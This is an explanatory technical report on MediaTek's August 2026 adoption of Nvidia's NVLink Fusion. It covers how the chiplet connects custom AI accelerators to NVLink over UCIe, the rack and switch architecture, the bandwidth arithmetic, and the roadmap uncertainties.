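# MediaTek's adoption of Nvidia NVLink Fusion for custom AI accelerators

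## What MediaTek and Nvidia announced, and the terms needed to follow it

On August 31, 2026, Nvidia, the largest supplier of chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer known mainly for smartphone processors, announced that MediaTek would adopt Nvidia's NVLink Fusion platform. NVLink is the high-speed network that connects the AI processors in an Nvidia rack. NVLink Fusion is the program and set of parts that let other companies' chips join that network and sit in racks of Nvidia's design. MediaTek designs custom AI chips for other companies, and it will offer those companies NVLink Fusion as the foundation for their designs. The joint release lists the intended buyers as hyperscalers (the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers), other cloud providers, and developers of frontier AI models (NVIDIA, 2026).

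The two companies list three technologies that surround the customer's own chip. The first is the NVLink Fusion chiplet, which connects that chip to NVLink. A chiplet is a small piece of silicon, or die, packaged with other dies so that they work as one larger chip. The second is NVLink-C2C, a short-range link that runs mainly between an accelerator and a central processor (CPU), such as Nvidia's planned Rosa. The third is NVHBM, Nvidia's variant of the stacked memory that AI chips use. The same release also covers chips for personal computers and cars, and Nvidia's purchase of $3.5 billion in MediaTek bonds.

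### Custom accelerators and the firms that design them

An accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic in AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which Nvidia sells to any buyer. In this report, an XPU is an accelerator designed for one company's own needs. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA and Mediatek Ink $3.5B Investment Deal, Accelerate NVLink Fusion Adoption* gives Google's TPU, Meta's MTIA and OpenAI's Jalapeno as examples. ASIC, short for application-specific integrated circuit, is an older and broader term for any chip designed for a single task or customer, whether or not it is used for AI. MediaTek calls its custom-accelerator work its data-center ASIC business.

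Large AI companies order custom AI chips partly to escape Nvidia's prices. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek* lists Amazon's cloud arm AWS, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among those trying to depend less on expensive GPUs. Ansari (2026), in *MediaTek’s AI ASICs growth to offset smartphone weakness*, also cites performance and total cost of ownership, which is what a chip costs over its whole life, including electricity and cooling. Custom chips can perform better because they are specialized. A GPU has to suit every buyer, but a company that knows its chips will only answer chatbot queries, or rank posts in a feed, can use the silicon for the circuits those jobs need and leave out the rest. The company has to pay for the design before the first chip exists, so it must install accelerators in very large numbers to make the cost per chip low enough to be worthwhile.

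Most of these companies hire a design partner, such as MediaTek, to help take a chip from idea to factory. MediaTek owns no factories, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes its most advanced chips. MediaTek turns the customer's architecture into a physical layout of circuits and wires, sends the finished layout to the factory (a step called tape-out), and gets the first chips working when they come back. It also supplies reusable circuit blocks, including memory interfaces, links between dies, and SerDes, the circuits that combine many slow parallel signals into one very fast serial stream (MediaTek, 2025). Its larger rival Broadcom does similar work on Google's TPUs and Meta's MTIA, according to DIGITIMES.

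NVLink Fusion is one of two routes that MediaTek now offers. *MediaTek expands from smartphones into AI infrastructure* (Peddie and Maher, 2026) describes the other as a full custom design, in which MediaTek is responsible for the complete accelerator, including compute, memory interfaces, and input and output, through to working silicon. A MediaTek customer can therefore have an XPU without taking any part of it from Nvidia. NVLink Fusion adds a way to make many XPUs work as one machine.

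### Why the link between accelerators limits speed

Large AI models need many accelerators partly because one accelerator has too little memory to hold them. A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that an accelerator must read repeatedly as it works. Ordinary memory is too slow for this, so designers mount stacks of DRAM dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside the processor. Each stack sits on a logic die called the base die and connects to the processor through thousands of short wires. A package has room for only a few stacks, and the largest accelerators now on sale hold roughly 300 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so its weights alone need at least four accelerators. The model also needs memory for the KV cache, which stores data for each conversation in progress. Operators usually spread a model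 over more chips than the minimum, because each chip then has fewer weights to read and the model can produce each word sooner.

Splitting a model across accelerators creates traffic between them. One method gives every accelerator a slice of each layer. Each computes a partial answer, and these must all be added together, in an operation called an all-reduce, before the next layer can start. Another method suits models made up of "experts", sub-networks of which only a few handle any given word. NVIDIA explains in a technical post on NVHBM that different experts are on different GPUs, so intermediate results have to travel across the rack to the right expert and back. With either method, the exchange happens in layer after layer for every word, and accelerators sit idle while they wait for data.

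Suppose, for illustration, that a step takes 1 millisecond of computing and 0.2 milliseconds of waiting for other chips. The accelerator is then busy 83% of the time. If the link were nine times slower, the wait would grow to 1.8 milliseconds, and the same accelerator would be busy 36% of the time at the same price. Engineers can overlap part of the wait with other work, but seldom all of it.

A measurement published by Nvidia supports this. *How XPUs Meet a World-Class AI Factory*, which Nvidia posted a week before the MediaTek announcement, compares GPUs of one generation with and without a network that joins 72 of them. "AI factory" is Nvidia's name for a data center that runs AI. When running DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 70 to 100 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, each networked GPU produced more than ten times as much output as a GPU without that network. Nvidia ran this test itself,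 on one model, and the tenfold gap applies to the middle of the range of speeds. An XPU with a different balance of compute and memory than these GPUs would gain by a different amount, and Nvidia has given no such figure for one.

The scale-up network connects the accelerators inside a rack. It lets them read and write each other's memory directly, so software can treat the whole rack as one large accelerator. The scale-out network connects racks as separate machines, usually over Ethernet or InfiniBand, so that a system can grow to many thousands of chips. It is much slower per chip than the scale-up network.

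The scale-out network was slower than NVLink by a factor of about 9 when traffic is counted in one direction for both. When NVIDIA (2025) launched NVLink Fusion, it gave NVLink's bandwidth as 1.8 terabytes per second per GPU and the scale-out network's as up to 800 gigabits per second, which is 100 gigabytes per second at eight bits to the byte. Those figures give a ratio of 18 to 1 because Nvidia adds up both directions of traffic for NVLink, while makers of network equipment normally quote one. Nvidia's claim that NVLink runs 14 times faster than PCIe Gen5, the standard slot in a server, likewise works out only if the slot's two directions are added together. The gap is still wide enough that operators keep the parts of a model that exchange the most data inside one scale-up network, and the size and speed of that network then limit how large a model they can serve quickly. The sixth and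 current generation of NVLink doubles the bandwidth per accelerator to 3.6 terabytes per second.

A company with a good XPU still has a slow system if its scale-up network is poor. Building a good network means developing switches, cables and software in addition to the chip, and NVLink Fusion is meant to replace that work.

### What is new since May 2025

MediaTek had already been a partner in NVLink Fusion for fifteen months. Nvidia launched the program in May 2025 at Computex, a trade show in Taipei. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that NVLink had until then been available only on Nvidia's own platform. Nvidia named six companies among the first to adopt it for custom AI chips. MediaTek, Marvell and Alchip design chips for other companies, Astera Labs makes connectivity parts, and Synopsys and Cadence sell design software and ready-made circuit blocks. Nvidia said the six companies' design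 services were available immediately. MediaTek told data-center customers that they could start designing that day and plan for tape-outs in early 2026.

CRN's *Nvidia Reveals Offering To Build Semi-Custom AI Systems With Hyperscalers* (2025) reported a briefing in which Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, described only two arrangements, pairing either a customer's CPU with Nvidia's GPUs or a customer's accelerator with Nvidia's CPUs. The offer excluded companies that wanted neither an Nvidia GPU nor an Nvidia CPU, though Harris called it "a starting point". The chiplet that connects an accelerator to NVLink had only reached tape-out, and Harris had no customers to announce. Fifteen months later, Nvidia and MediaTek did not cite any XPU that had resulted from the 2025 offer.

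In August 2026, Nvidia and MediaTek announced a more complete offering, which Nvidia calls "a prebuilt, prequalified and system-prevalidated foundation for multi-die XPU development". A modern accelerator combines several dies in one package, with memory stacks and connecting dies around the compute dies. Any joint between dies can fail, and one bad joint can ruin a package even if every die works. Qualification is the testing that shows a part will survive heat and years of use. Validation shows that the parts work together, in this case up to the level of the rack. If Nvidia and MediaTek have done this once for the parts around the customer's compute die, each customer need not pay to repeat it. That work can't cover the compute die itself, which does not yet exist, or the joints between it and the other parts. The companies have not published what they tested, or on which silicon.

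Memory is the clearest addition. Usually, the memory maker supplies the HBM stack, and the accelerator designer supplies the memory controller, the circuit that manages reads and writes, on the accelerator's own die. NVHBM moves the controller into the base die of the stack. Nvidia added NVHBM to NVLink Fusion on August 26, five days before the MediaTek news, and the first customer it named was Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs.

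The offer also includes packaging and manufacturing. A customer brings its XPU design to MediaTek, adjusts the connections, memory, packaging and power to its workload, and relies on MediaTek and Nvidia for nearly everything outside the compute die. The choice of CPU has widened from Nvidia's alone to Rosa and "other compatible processors". The companies say the platform will follow future Nvidia architectures, so a customer's second and third chips could move to newer versions of NVLink along with Nvidia's own GPUs. In May 2025 MediaTek also promised "multi-generational solutions", but it did not tie them to a platform of this scope.

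ServeTheHome concludes that the deal contains no significant technology that Nvidia had not already shown. The dates support this, since the chiplet goes back to 2025, MediaTek had already used NVLink-C2C in a desktop chip it developed with Nvidia, and Nvidia had announced NVHBM five days earlier. ServeTheHome says the deal changes distribution, because Nvidia had been offering the technology directly to chip designers and MediaTek can now pass it on to its own customers. That is true of the memory and of the package as a whole, but MediaTek was already offering to build custom chips around the NVLink connection in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) describes the change more precisely. NVHBM had one named customer, and with MediaTek it gained "a channel", a seller that can take it to companies Nvidia does not deal with directly. The August 2026 announcement looks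 like a large extension of an existing partnership that had yet to show a product.

### What the companies left open

Nvidia and MediaTek did not name a customer for the platform or a chip that will use it. They did not give a date for a first design or delivery, or a price for the chiplet, the memory or the right to use either. They did not say whether the arrangement commits MediaTek to using NVLink or Nvidia to working with MediaTek.

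Other sources suggest that the partnership is not exclusive for either company. In September 2026, Nvidia listed sixteen NVLink Fusion partners, including MediaTek's competitors Marvell, Alchip and GUC. Marvell (2026) had announced a similar partnership in March, which included a $2 billion investment from Nvidia. ABI Research says MediaTek supports UALink, an open standard that competes with NVLink, and MediaTek still sells the full custom route.

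The timing is less clear. The CPU named in the release, Rosa, is a generation after Vera, which Nvidia currently pairs with its accelerators. This suggests that the companies are planning for later systems. MediaTek's schedule is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* (Liu, 2026) reports that the next accelerator for MediaTek's major customer and the first revenue from its second customer are both due in 2028. The August announcement doesn't link either project to NVLink Fusion.

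In a statement attached to the release, MediaTek says the text describes the collaboration and is not a business, revenue or earnings forecast under Taiwanese law. The company gives no assurance that the collaboration will reach any particular milestone or level of performance. Listed companies routinely add such statements, and much of this one is standard. But MediaTek also lists the risk that customers may not accept the product designs in time. No customer has been named yet, and the rest of the offer depends on that acceptance.

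## How the NVLink Fusion chiplet connects a custom XPU to NVLink

A custom XPU gets its NVLink ports from the NVLink Fusion chiplet, a separate die that Nvidia designs and supplies finished. The fullest public description is Nvidia's *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion*, a set of slides for the Hot Interconnects conference in August 2025. The slides show the blocks in order and name the protocols, but not the individual messages. Nvidia's protocol resembles a public standard from the chip designer Arm, and that standard fills in some of the missing details.

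### One read, from start to finish

Suppose a program on XPU A needs a number stored in the memory of XPU B, in the same rack. The program runs on a compute element, one of many small processors on A's die. If A's designers have given the compute elements direct access to other XPUs' memory, the read works as follows.

1. The compute element issues a load instruction with an address. Software has already set aside part of A's address range to stand for memory on other XPUs, and this address falls in the part for B.
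2. The on-chip network, which links the compute elements to memory and to the edge of the die, carries the request to a UCIe block at the edge instead of to A's own HBM. UCIe, short for Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express, is an open standard for connecting dies inside a package.
3. The UCIe block sends the request across a very short stretch of wiring to the chiplet.
4. A circuit in the chiplet, which Nvidia calls a shim, translates the request into NVLink's format and passes it to an NVLink port.
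5. The port sends the request as a fast serial signal over copper to an NVLink switch, which forwards it to B.
6. B's chiplet translates the request back and passes it over UCIe to B's on-chip network, which fetches the number from B's HBM. B's compute elements take no part and can carry on with their own work.
7. The number travels back through the same blocks in reverse. In Arm's protocol every request has a transaction number, which lets A match the reply to the load that is waiting for it.

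The round trip crosses a UCIe link four times, twice on the way out and twice on the way back. An accelerator with NVLink ports on its own die would avoid the delay these crossings add. Nvidia has not published that delay in nanoseconds. It claims that transfers between XPUs have three times lower latency than over off-the-shelf Ethernet, with ten times the packet rate, but it does not describe the test or say whether the test used the chiplet.

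### The layers between the two dies

UCIe supplies the two lowest layers of the connection. The physical layer covers the wires, the clock and the tiny solder bumps that join the dies. It also tunes the link at start-up and can switch traffic away from a faulty lane. To make delivery reliable, the die-to-die adapter above it adds a checksum to each unit of data, and the sender retransmits any unit whose checksum does not match on arrival.

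Errors are frequent enough at these speeds to make the adapter necessary. *Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2025), written by the Intel engineer who chairs the UCIe consortium, gives an error rate of one bit in a trillion at the standard's highest speed. At that rate, a link that carries 1.8 terabytes (14.4 trillion bits) per second would produce about 14 wrong bits every second in each direction.

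A protocol on top of UCIe defines what the data mean, and Nvidia's is "CHI-like, optimized for NVLink". CHI, the Coherent Hub Interface, is Arm's protocol for chips in which many processors share memory. Its main purpose is to keep cached copies of data consistent. If one processor caches a value and another changes the original, the cached copy is out of date. CHI uses messages called snoops to find and deal with such copies. Other messages carry requests, data and acknowledgements.

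Arm's *AMBA CHI Chip-to-Chip (C2C) Architecture Specification* (2024) extends CHI from one die to several. It packs messages into 256-byte containers that fit UCIe's own units, so a single container can hold a read request, data for an earlier request and an acknowledgement. Nvidia's slides refer to this packing method by name, and Nvidia also helped make it possible. The first version of UCIe offered error checking only for two older protocols, PCIe and CXL, so anyone who used CHI had to build their own. *UCIe 1.1 Provides Streaming Protocol Solution for Error Detection and Replay*, by Denman of Nvidia and Socal of Arm, explains how the next version opened the adapter's error checking to CHI and other protocols. It warns that without a common method, chiplets that carried CHI over UCIe might not work together.

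The customer's die never handles NVLink, which begins on the far side of the shim. According to the slides, the chiplet contains everything specific to NVLink and presents a standard interface to the XPU. The two UCIe layers of that interface are standard, but the protocol above them is less so, because Nvidia has adapted it for its own network.

### What the XPU can do through the chiplet

The chiplet lets an XPU read and write other XPUs' memory, and it supports atomic operations and reductions. An atomic operation reads a value, changes it and writes it back in one uninterruptible step. Suppose a shared counter is at 5 and two XPUs each add 1. If both read 5 before either writes, both write 6 and one addition is lost. With atomic additions, the counter reaches 7. For reductions, such as the all-reduce between layers, the NVLink switches can do the addition instead of the XPUs.

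Nvidia's list does not include snoops between XPUs, so the protocol's resemblance to CHI does not guarantee that the hardware will keep cached copies consistent across the rack. Software may have to prevent an XPU from using an old copy of another XPU's data.

The XPU's designers also choose which parts of their die can reach other XPUs' memory. According to NVIDIA, they can expose that memory only to DMA (direct memory access) engines, which copy data in bulk, or they can build access into the compute elements. The slides do not cover the drawbacks, but the main ones follow from how such circuits work.

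With DMA engines alone, software gives an engine a source, a destination and a length. The engine copies the block into local memory and signals when it has finished. The compute elements read only local memory, so their design can stay simple, and engineers have just a few units to connect to the chiplet and test. However, the copy takes up local memory, and every transfer has a set-up delay. Suppose set-up takes 1 microsecond. At 1.8 TB/s, a 64-kilobyte block takes only about 0.036 microseconds to send, so an engine that handled one block at a time would leave the link idle for more than 96% of the time. Larger blocks or many simultaneous transfers reduce the idle time, but a program that needs a few bytes from an unpredictable address still has to wait for the set-up.

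Direct access from the compute elements removes the set-up and the extra copy. Nvidia's own GPUs work this way. Nvidia's NVSHMEM library can give a program a pointer to another GPU's memory, so the program can read and write it directly (gangmuk, *GPU Communication Architecture*, 2025).

The difficulty is keeping track of unfinished reads. If a round trip takes 1 microsecond (again an illustrative figure), keeping a 1.8 TB/s link full requires 1.8 megabytes of data in flight at all times, or about 28,000 reads of 64 bytes each. The compute elements need circuits to track these reads, to translate and check remote addresses, and to recover when a reply never comes because another XPU has failed. DMA engines need just as much data in flight, but their tracking circuits sit in a few places instead of in every compute element.

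The better choice probably depends on the workload. If a compiler can plan all the data movement in advance, DMA engines work almost as well as direct access. Models with many experts would gain more from direct access, because they send small pieces of data to destinations that change with every word. A designer can also provide both, but then has more circuits to build and test.

### How many UCIe lanes the connection needs

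The link between the dies must be at least as fast as the chiplet's NVLink ports, or the XPU cannot use their full bandwidth. Sixth-generation NVLink gives each accelerator 3.6 TB/s, or 1.8 TB/s in each direction.

For example, UCIe's version for advanced packages groups lanes into modules of 64 in each direction. At 32 gigabits per second per lane, a module carries 64 × 32 = 2,048 gigabits per second, or 256 gigabytes per second, each way. Dividing 1,800 by 256 gives 7.03, so the connection needs eight modules.

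That count leaves out the space that headers take up. In Arm's container format for UCIe, 16 of the 256 bytes are headers, and the rest is divided into twelve 20-byte slots. A message with 64 bytes of data fills four slots, so a full container holds three such messages, or 192 bytes of data, which is 75% of the total. Carrying 1.8 TB/s of data would then take 2.4 TB/s of raw capacity, or ten modules, and requests need some room as well. But Nvidia's protocol may pack data more tightly than Arm's, and NVLink's quoted speed probably includes its own headers, which would reduce the amount of data to carry. Eight to ten modules is a reasonable estimate for this lane speed.

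UCIe's maximum speed was 32 gigabits per second until August 2025, when version 3.0 added 48 and 64 (Das Sharma, *UCIe 3.0 Specification*). The table shows how the answer changes. The last column uses the consortium's target for bandwidth per millimeter of die edge, which implies that each module takes up about 0.39 millimeters of edge.

| Speed per lane | One module, each way | Modules before overhead | Modules with Arm's packing | Die edge |
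|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 Gb/s | 256 GB/s | 8 | 10 | 3.1–3.9 mm |
| 48 Gb/s | 384 GB/s | 5 | 7 | 1.9–2.7 mm |
| 64 Gb/s | 512 GB/s | 4 | 5 | 1.6–1.9 mm |

Engineers have already built circuits that reach the target for the slowest of these speeds. *A 0.29 pJ/b 5.27 Tb/s/mm UCIe Advanced Package Link* describes one on a 3-nanometer process. Its 5.27 terabits per second per millimeter is exactly half the consortium's figure for 32 gigabits per second, probably because the consortium adds both directions together and the paper's figure covers only one.

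Nvidia has not disclosed the chiplet's lane speed or its number of modules. The faster speeds are possible, since Converge Digest's *Alphawave Semi Tapes Out 64 Gbps UCIe Gen3 on TSMC 3nm* reports a finished design for the fastest, 64 Gbps. ServeTheHome guesses that UCIe 3.0 will appear in products in 2028 or 2029, because chip design usually takes three to four years.

The speed on the NVLink side is also slightly uncertain. Nvidia lists 3.6 TB/s per XPU on its product page, but it gave 3 TB/s for the same generation in September 2026, when it announced that the chipmaker d-Matrix would use NVLink Fusion. It did not explain the difference. At 3 TB/s, six modules would be enough before overhead. Nvidia's 2025 roadmap shows 5.4 TB/s for the next generation, which would need eleven modules at 32 gigabits per second.

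### What it means to receive a finished die

For custom XPUs, Nvidia supplies the NVLink circuits as a chiplet rather than licensing a design for customers to build into their own dies. It does something close to licensing a design for custom CPUs, which get a licensed version of NVLink-C2C. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers* stresses that Nvidia is not opening up NVLink or its switches with this program.

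The customer avoids some of the hardest circuit design in the XPU by using Nvidia's chiplet. NVLink's SerDes must send very fast signals through a rack's connectors and copper, and a company that licensed the design would have to make it work on its own manufacturing process. Because the chiplet is a separate die, Nvidia does this work once, on a process it chooses. Nvidia says customers get the same access to NVLink's capabilities as it has itself.

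The customer can't change what is inside the chiplet. If it wants a different packet format or finds a fault in the NVLink logic, it has to go to Nvidia. Nvidia's software diagram also shows Nvidia firmware and an Nvidia library working alongside the customer's driver, so part of the XPU's behavior depends on code the customer doesn't control.

Nvidia argues that UCIe protects customers from lock-in because it is an open standard, so they can choose other options for current or future chips. This is partly true. A compute die with UCIe ports could in principle connect to another company's chiplet, and the customer would keep its work on the lower layers. But the other chiplet would have to support Nvidia's variant of CHI, or the customer would have to change the logic on its own die. The chiplet's bumps would also have to line up with those on the compute die. Switching would probably require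 a new version of the compute die, though this would be cheaper than starting again.

#### Space at the edge of the die

HBM, the CPU link and the network all compete for space along the edge of an accelerator die, and a chiplet should reduce the crowding. Lightmatter's *Scale-Up is a Problem Made for Photonics* estimates that the SerDes used for scale-up networks carry 1 to 2 terabits per second per millimeter of edge, against 8 to 20 for UCIe in advanced packages. NVLink's 3.6 TB/s, which counts both directions, equals 28.8 terabits per second. If Lightmatter's figures also count both directions, SerDes on the compute die would take up 14 to 29 millimeters of its edge, while UCIe would take less than 4. That is a large saving, since the largest die that standard factory equipment can print measures about 26 by 33 millimeters.

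Lightmatter sells optical links, so it has an interest in making electrical ones look bulky, and Nvidia's SerDes may be denser than Lightmatter estimates. Even if the SerDes were twice as dense as estimated, UCIe would take up much less of the XPU's edge. The bulky SerDes circuits move to the chiplet, which needs space in the package.

#### Packaging

The chiplet has to sit right beside the compute die because, in advanced packages, UCIe reaches less than 2 millimeters, over very fine wiring in a piece of silicon beneath the dies. HBM stacks also have to sit close to the compute die, so the chiplet competes with them for the best positions. A cheaper version of UCIe for ordinary packages reaches up to 25 millimeters, but by Das Sharma's figures it has only about a sixth of the bandwidth per millimeter at 32 gigabits per second. The same 3.6 TB/s would then need about 16 millimeters of edge,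 which would lose most of the saving.

The extra link uses little power. The consortium's target is 0.3 picojoules per bit at 32 gigabits per second, or about 9 watts for 28.8 terabits per second, while Nvidia's examples assume XPUs that draw 2,000 watts. The chiplet's SerDes use additional power, but an XPU with NVLink on its own die would need SerDes too.

Heat is harder to manage when the dies come from different companies, because each die has its own temperature limit. UCIe 3.0 includes a shared wire on which any die that gets too hot can signal, and all the dies then slow down to a level agreed in advance. Nvidia describes its chiplet as compatible with UCIe's physical and link layers but does not say whether it includes this feature. Customers would want to know whether the chiplet can slow down their compute die, and at what temperature.

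#### Testing and debugging

Engineers can't find a fault on this link by attaching an instrument to it, as they normally would, because the bumps between the dies are too small to probe and the package covers the wires. Das Sharma's slides describe the alternative that UCIe has offered since version 2.0, in which test equipment reaches a buried die through another die that has pins on the outside of the package.

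If a read from another XPU sometimes fails to return, the fault could be in the customer's on-chip network, a bump, Nvidia's shim or the rack. The customer can inspect its own die in full, but for the chiplet it sees only what Nvidia's tools report. Nvidia supplies tools for monitoring and debugging NVLink, along with factory tests for the compute tray and the rack, and these should locate many faults. A fault that appears only when the two dies interact will need engineers from the customer and Nvidia, and often from MediaTek, which is responsible for the layout and packaging. Nvidia and MediaTek have not said who pays when a finished package fails.

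### Copper and optical versions

The version of the chiplet in Nvidia's 2025 slides is electrical. Its ports send signals to the switches over copper cables, and all 72 accelerators are in one rack. At these speeds, a signal in copper fades after a meter or so. A scale-up network that spans several racks therefore needs optical links, which convert the electrical signal to light and send it through glass fiber.

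NVIDIA's August release (2026) says the chiplet connects XPUs to NVLink "using NVIDIA photonics or electrical interconnects". According to Lightmatter, Nvidia announced the extension to optics at GTC Taipei earlier that year. Two optics companies joined the program around the same time. Semiconductor Today's *Ayar Labs joins NVIDIA NVLink Fusion ecosystem to bring CPO* (2026) reports that Ayar Labs is making its products compatible with Nvidia's optical and SerDes technologies. CPO, or co-packaged optics, puts the parts that convert signals to light in the same package as the chip. Counterpoint Research's *Lightmatter Joins NVLink Fusion Club* (2026) describes a similar plan at Lightmatter, which will also offer parts that sit just outside the package.

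Compatibility with Nvidia's SerDes suggests that the optical parts will receive the same electrical signals that now go to the copper cables. If so, the compute die and its UCIe link could stay the same in both versions, and a customer could choose between copper and fiber late in the design. Lightmatter says its optics need no change to the XPU's architecture, which is consistent with this interpretation. Nvidia has not confirmed this interpretation, and the optical version could be a different chiplet.

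Some of the optical technology is public. Lightmatter says its products follow a specification, which Nvidia helped write, for sending several colors of light in both directions over one fiber, with the lasers outside the package. Lightmatter's M1000 test platform uses 2.3 picojoules per bit, including the lasers. At that rate, 3.6 TB/s would take about 66 watts per XPU. The M1000 is not an NVLink product, so this is only a rough guide to the power an optical version might need.

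Nvidia has not published a date, speed or power figure for an optical chiplet. Counterpoint Research expects some of Lightmatter's parts to reach commercial volumes from the second half of 2026, but a customer also needs a compatible chiplet and switches. Nvidia plans co-packaged optics and networks of up to 1,152 accelerators for future NVLink systems. A MediaTek customer that starts with a 72-XPU rack can use copper, and would need the optical chiplet only for a scale-up network too large for copper.

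## The switches, rack and software the XPU joins

The copper links from each NVLink Fusion chiplet run to NVLink switches in the same rack. Nvidia calls this rack an NVL72, after the 72 accelerators it connects, and has sold it with its own GPUs since 2024. Amazon began renting out servers of the newest generation, Vera Rubin, on December 1, 2026, as Haranas reports in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (2026). An NVLink Fusion customer can use the same rack, switches and cables with XPUs in place of the GPUs.

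### Inside the 72-accelerator rack

The rack has 18 compute trays with four accelerators each. An NVIDIA Vera Rubin tray has four GPUs, two CPUs, eight cards for the scale-out network, and a chip that handles storage and security traffic. Nine switch trays sit in the middle of the rack, with ten compute trays on one side and eight on the other.

Every tray plugs into the spine, a set of four cable cartridges at the back of the rack. The spine holds about 5,000 copper cables totaling over two miles, so the average cable is a little over 60 centimeters long. Putting the switches in the middle helps keep the cables within copper's short range.

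The wiring is simplest in the NVLink 5 version, which NVIDIA describes in its 2025 slides. The rack has nine switch trays with two switch chips each, for a total of 18 chips. Each GPU has 18 links, one to each switch chip, and each switch chip has 72 ports, one for each GPU. A message between any two GPUs can go through any of the 18 chips and passes through only one.

If engineers wired 72 accelerators directly to one another without switches, each would have to divide its 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth among the other 71, leaving about 25 gigabytes per second for each pair. Switches let an accelerator send all its traffic to another at full speed or spread it over all 71.

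The layout also makes repairs easier. Nvidia says operators can replace a switch tray while the rack keeps running. Each tray carries a ninth of every accelerator's links, so removing one should reduce bandwidth by about 11%.

The trays, spine, power supply and cooling follow MGX, Nvidia's modular rack and server design. Nvidia gave the Blackwell version of the rack design to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, and more than 80 companies now make parts for MGX systems. Nvidia's diagram of a custom rack shows that customers can substitute their own accelerators, CPUs, network cards and scale-out switches, but it shows no substitute for the NVLink switch. The XPU has to work within the rack's space, power and cooling limits, with liquid coolant that arrives at up to 45°C.

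### Bandwidth now and on the roadmap

Nvidia introduced NVLink in 2016 and its first NVLink switch, for groups of eight GPUs, in 2018. NVLink 5 extended the network to 72 GPUs in 2024, and NVLink 6 doubled the speed. According to *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), the increase comes from doubling the links per GPU from 18 to 36. The bandwidth of a switch tray also doubled, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives the new figure as 28.8 TB/s.

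| Both directions added together | NVLink 5 | NVLink 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Links per accelerator | 18 | 36 |
| Bandwidth per accelerator | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| Bandwidth per switch tray | 14.4 TB/s | 28.8 TB/s |
| Bandwidth per 72-accelerator rack | 129.6 TB/s | 259.2 TB/s |

Multiplying the bandwidth per accelerator by 72 or the bandwidth per tray by nine gives the same rack totals, which Nvidia rounds to 130 and 260 TB/s. In May 2025, Nvidia estimated that each doubling of NVLink bandwidth can raise a rack's AI performance to 1.3 to 1.4 times its previous level.

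Nvidia's current plan, from March 2026, is to connect more accelerators in three larger systems. Kyber, a new rack design, holds 144 GPUs. The NVL576 joins eight 72-GPU racks with optical links and a second layer of switches, so a message between racks would typically cross three switches instead of one. The NVL1152 joins eight Kyber racks.

| System | Racks | Links | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
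| NVL72 | 1 | Copper | In use |
| Kyber NVL144 | 1 | Copper | Planned for 2027; reportedly delayed to 2028 |
| NVL576 | 8 | Copper within racks, optical between them | Nvidia has an internal prototype |
| NVL1152 | 8 (Kyber) | Optical between racks; undecided within them | Planned for the Feynman generation, due in 2028 |

*Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives the dates. Nvidia's 2025 roadmap used some of the same names for different machines because Nvidia was then counting the dies inside each GPU package. "NVL144" meant the rack that Nvidia later renamed Vera Rubin NVL72, and "NVL576" meant a single Kyber rack.

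The 2025 roadmap's 5.4 TB/s for NVLink 7 is also in doubt. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, give 14.4 terabits per second each way for a GPU in the Kyber rack, or 3.6 TB/s with both directions added. That is no faster than NVLink 6. If they are right, Kyber would connect more accelerators without giving each one a faster link.

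Kyber's arrival date is unclear. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported a delay to 2028 because of trouble making the midplane, the large circuit board that replaces the cable spine. Nvidia had also dropped a stopgap design after customers objected, according to James (2026) in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*. 龙's Chinese account of the same report, *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, adds that the NVL576 would probably also be late or ship only in small numbers.

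Nvidia denied that Kyber was delayed and said its roadmap had not changed (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). A few days later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated that the roadmap was intact but did not address the Kyber reports (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). In November, Nvidia announced a scientific GPU with NVLink 7 for 2028 (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7*), but that date is for a different product and does not settle whether Kyber is delayed.

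A MediaTek customer can therefore count on 72 accelerators per scale-up network. Nvidia advertises 1,152 for the future, but reaching that number requires a rack it has not yet shipped.

### How the switches add numbers

NVLink switches can do arithmetic on the data passing through them, which Nvidia calls SHARP and which is mainly used for the all-reduce. Suppose each of 72 XPUs has 1 gigabyte of numbers to add to the others', and each can send and receive at the NVLink 6 speed of 1.8 TB/s in each direction at the same time.

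If the switches only forward data, the XPUs have to do the adding. A common method arranges them in a ring:

1. Each XPU divides its gigabyte into 72 pieces of about 14 megabytes.
2. At every step, each XPU sends one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers to that piece. After 71 steps, each XPU holds one finished piece of the sum.
3. The XPUs pass the finished pieces around the ring for another 71 steps, until each has all 72.

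Each XPU has then sent 142 pieces, or 142/72 = 1.97 gigabytes, and received the same amount. At 1.8 TB/s this takes about 1.10 milliseconds. The count matches NVIDIA's formula for a ring of N GPUs, which is 2N − 2 steps and (4N − 4)/N times the data, sent and received together.

When the switches do the addition, each XPU sends its gigabyte only once. The switch chips add the matching numbers from all 72 XPUs and send the sums to every XPU, so each XPU also receives one gigabyte. The two transfers can overlap almost completely, because the switches can return the first sums while later numbers are still arriving. The operation then takes 1/1,800 of a second, or about 0.56 milliseconds. This is consistent with NVIDIA's general statement that SHARP halves the data transferred.

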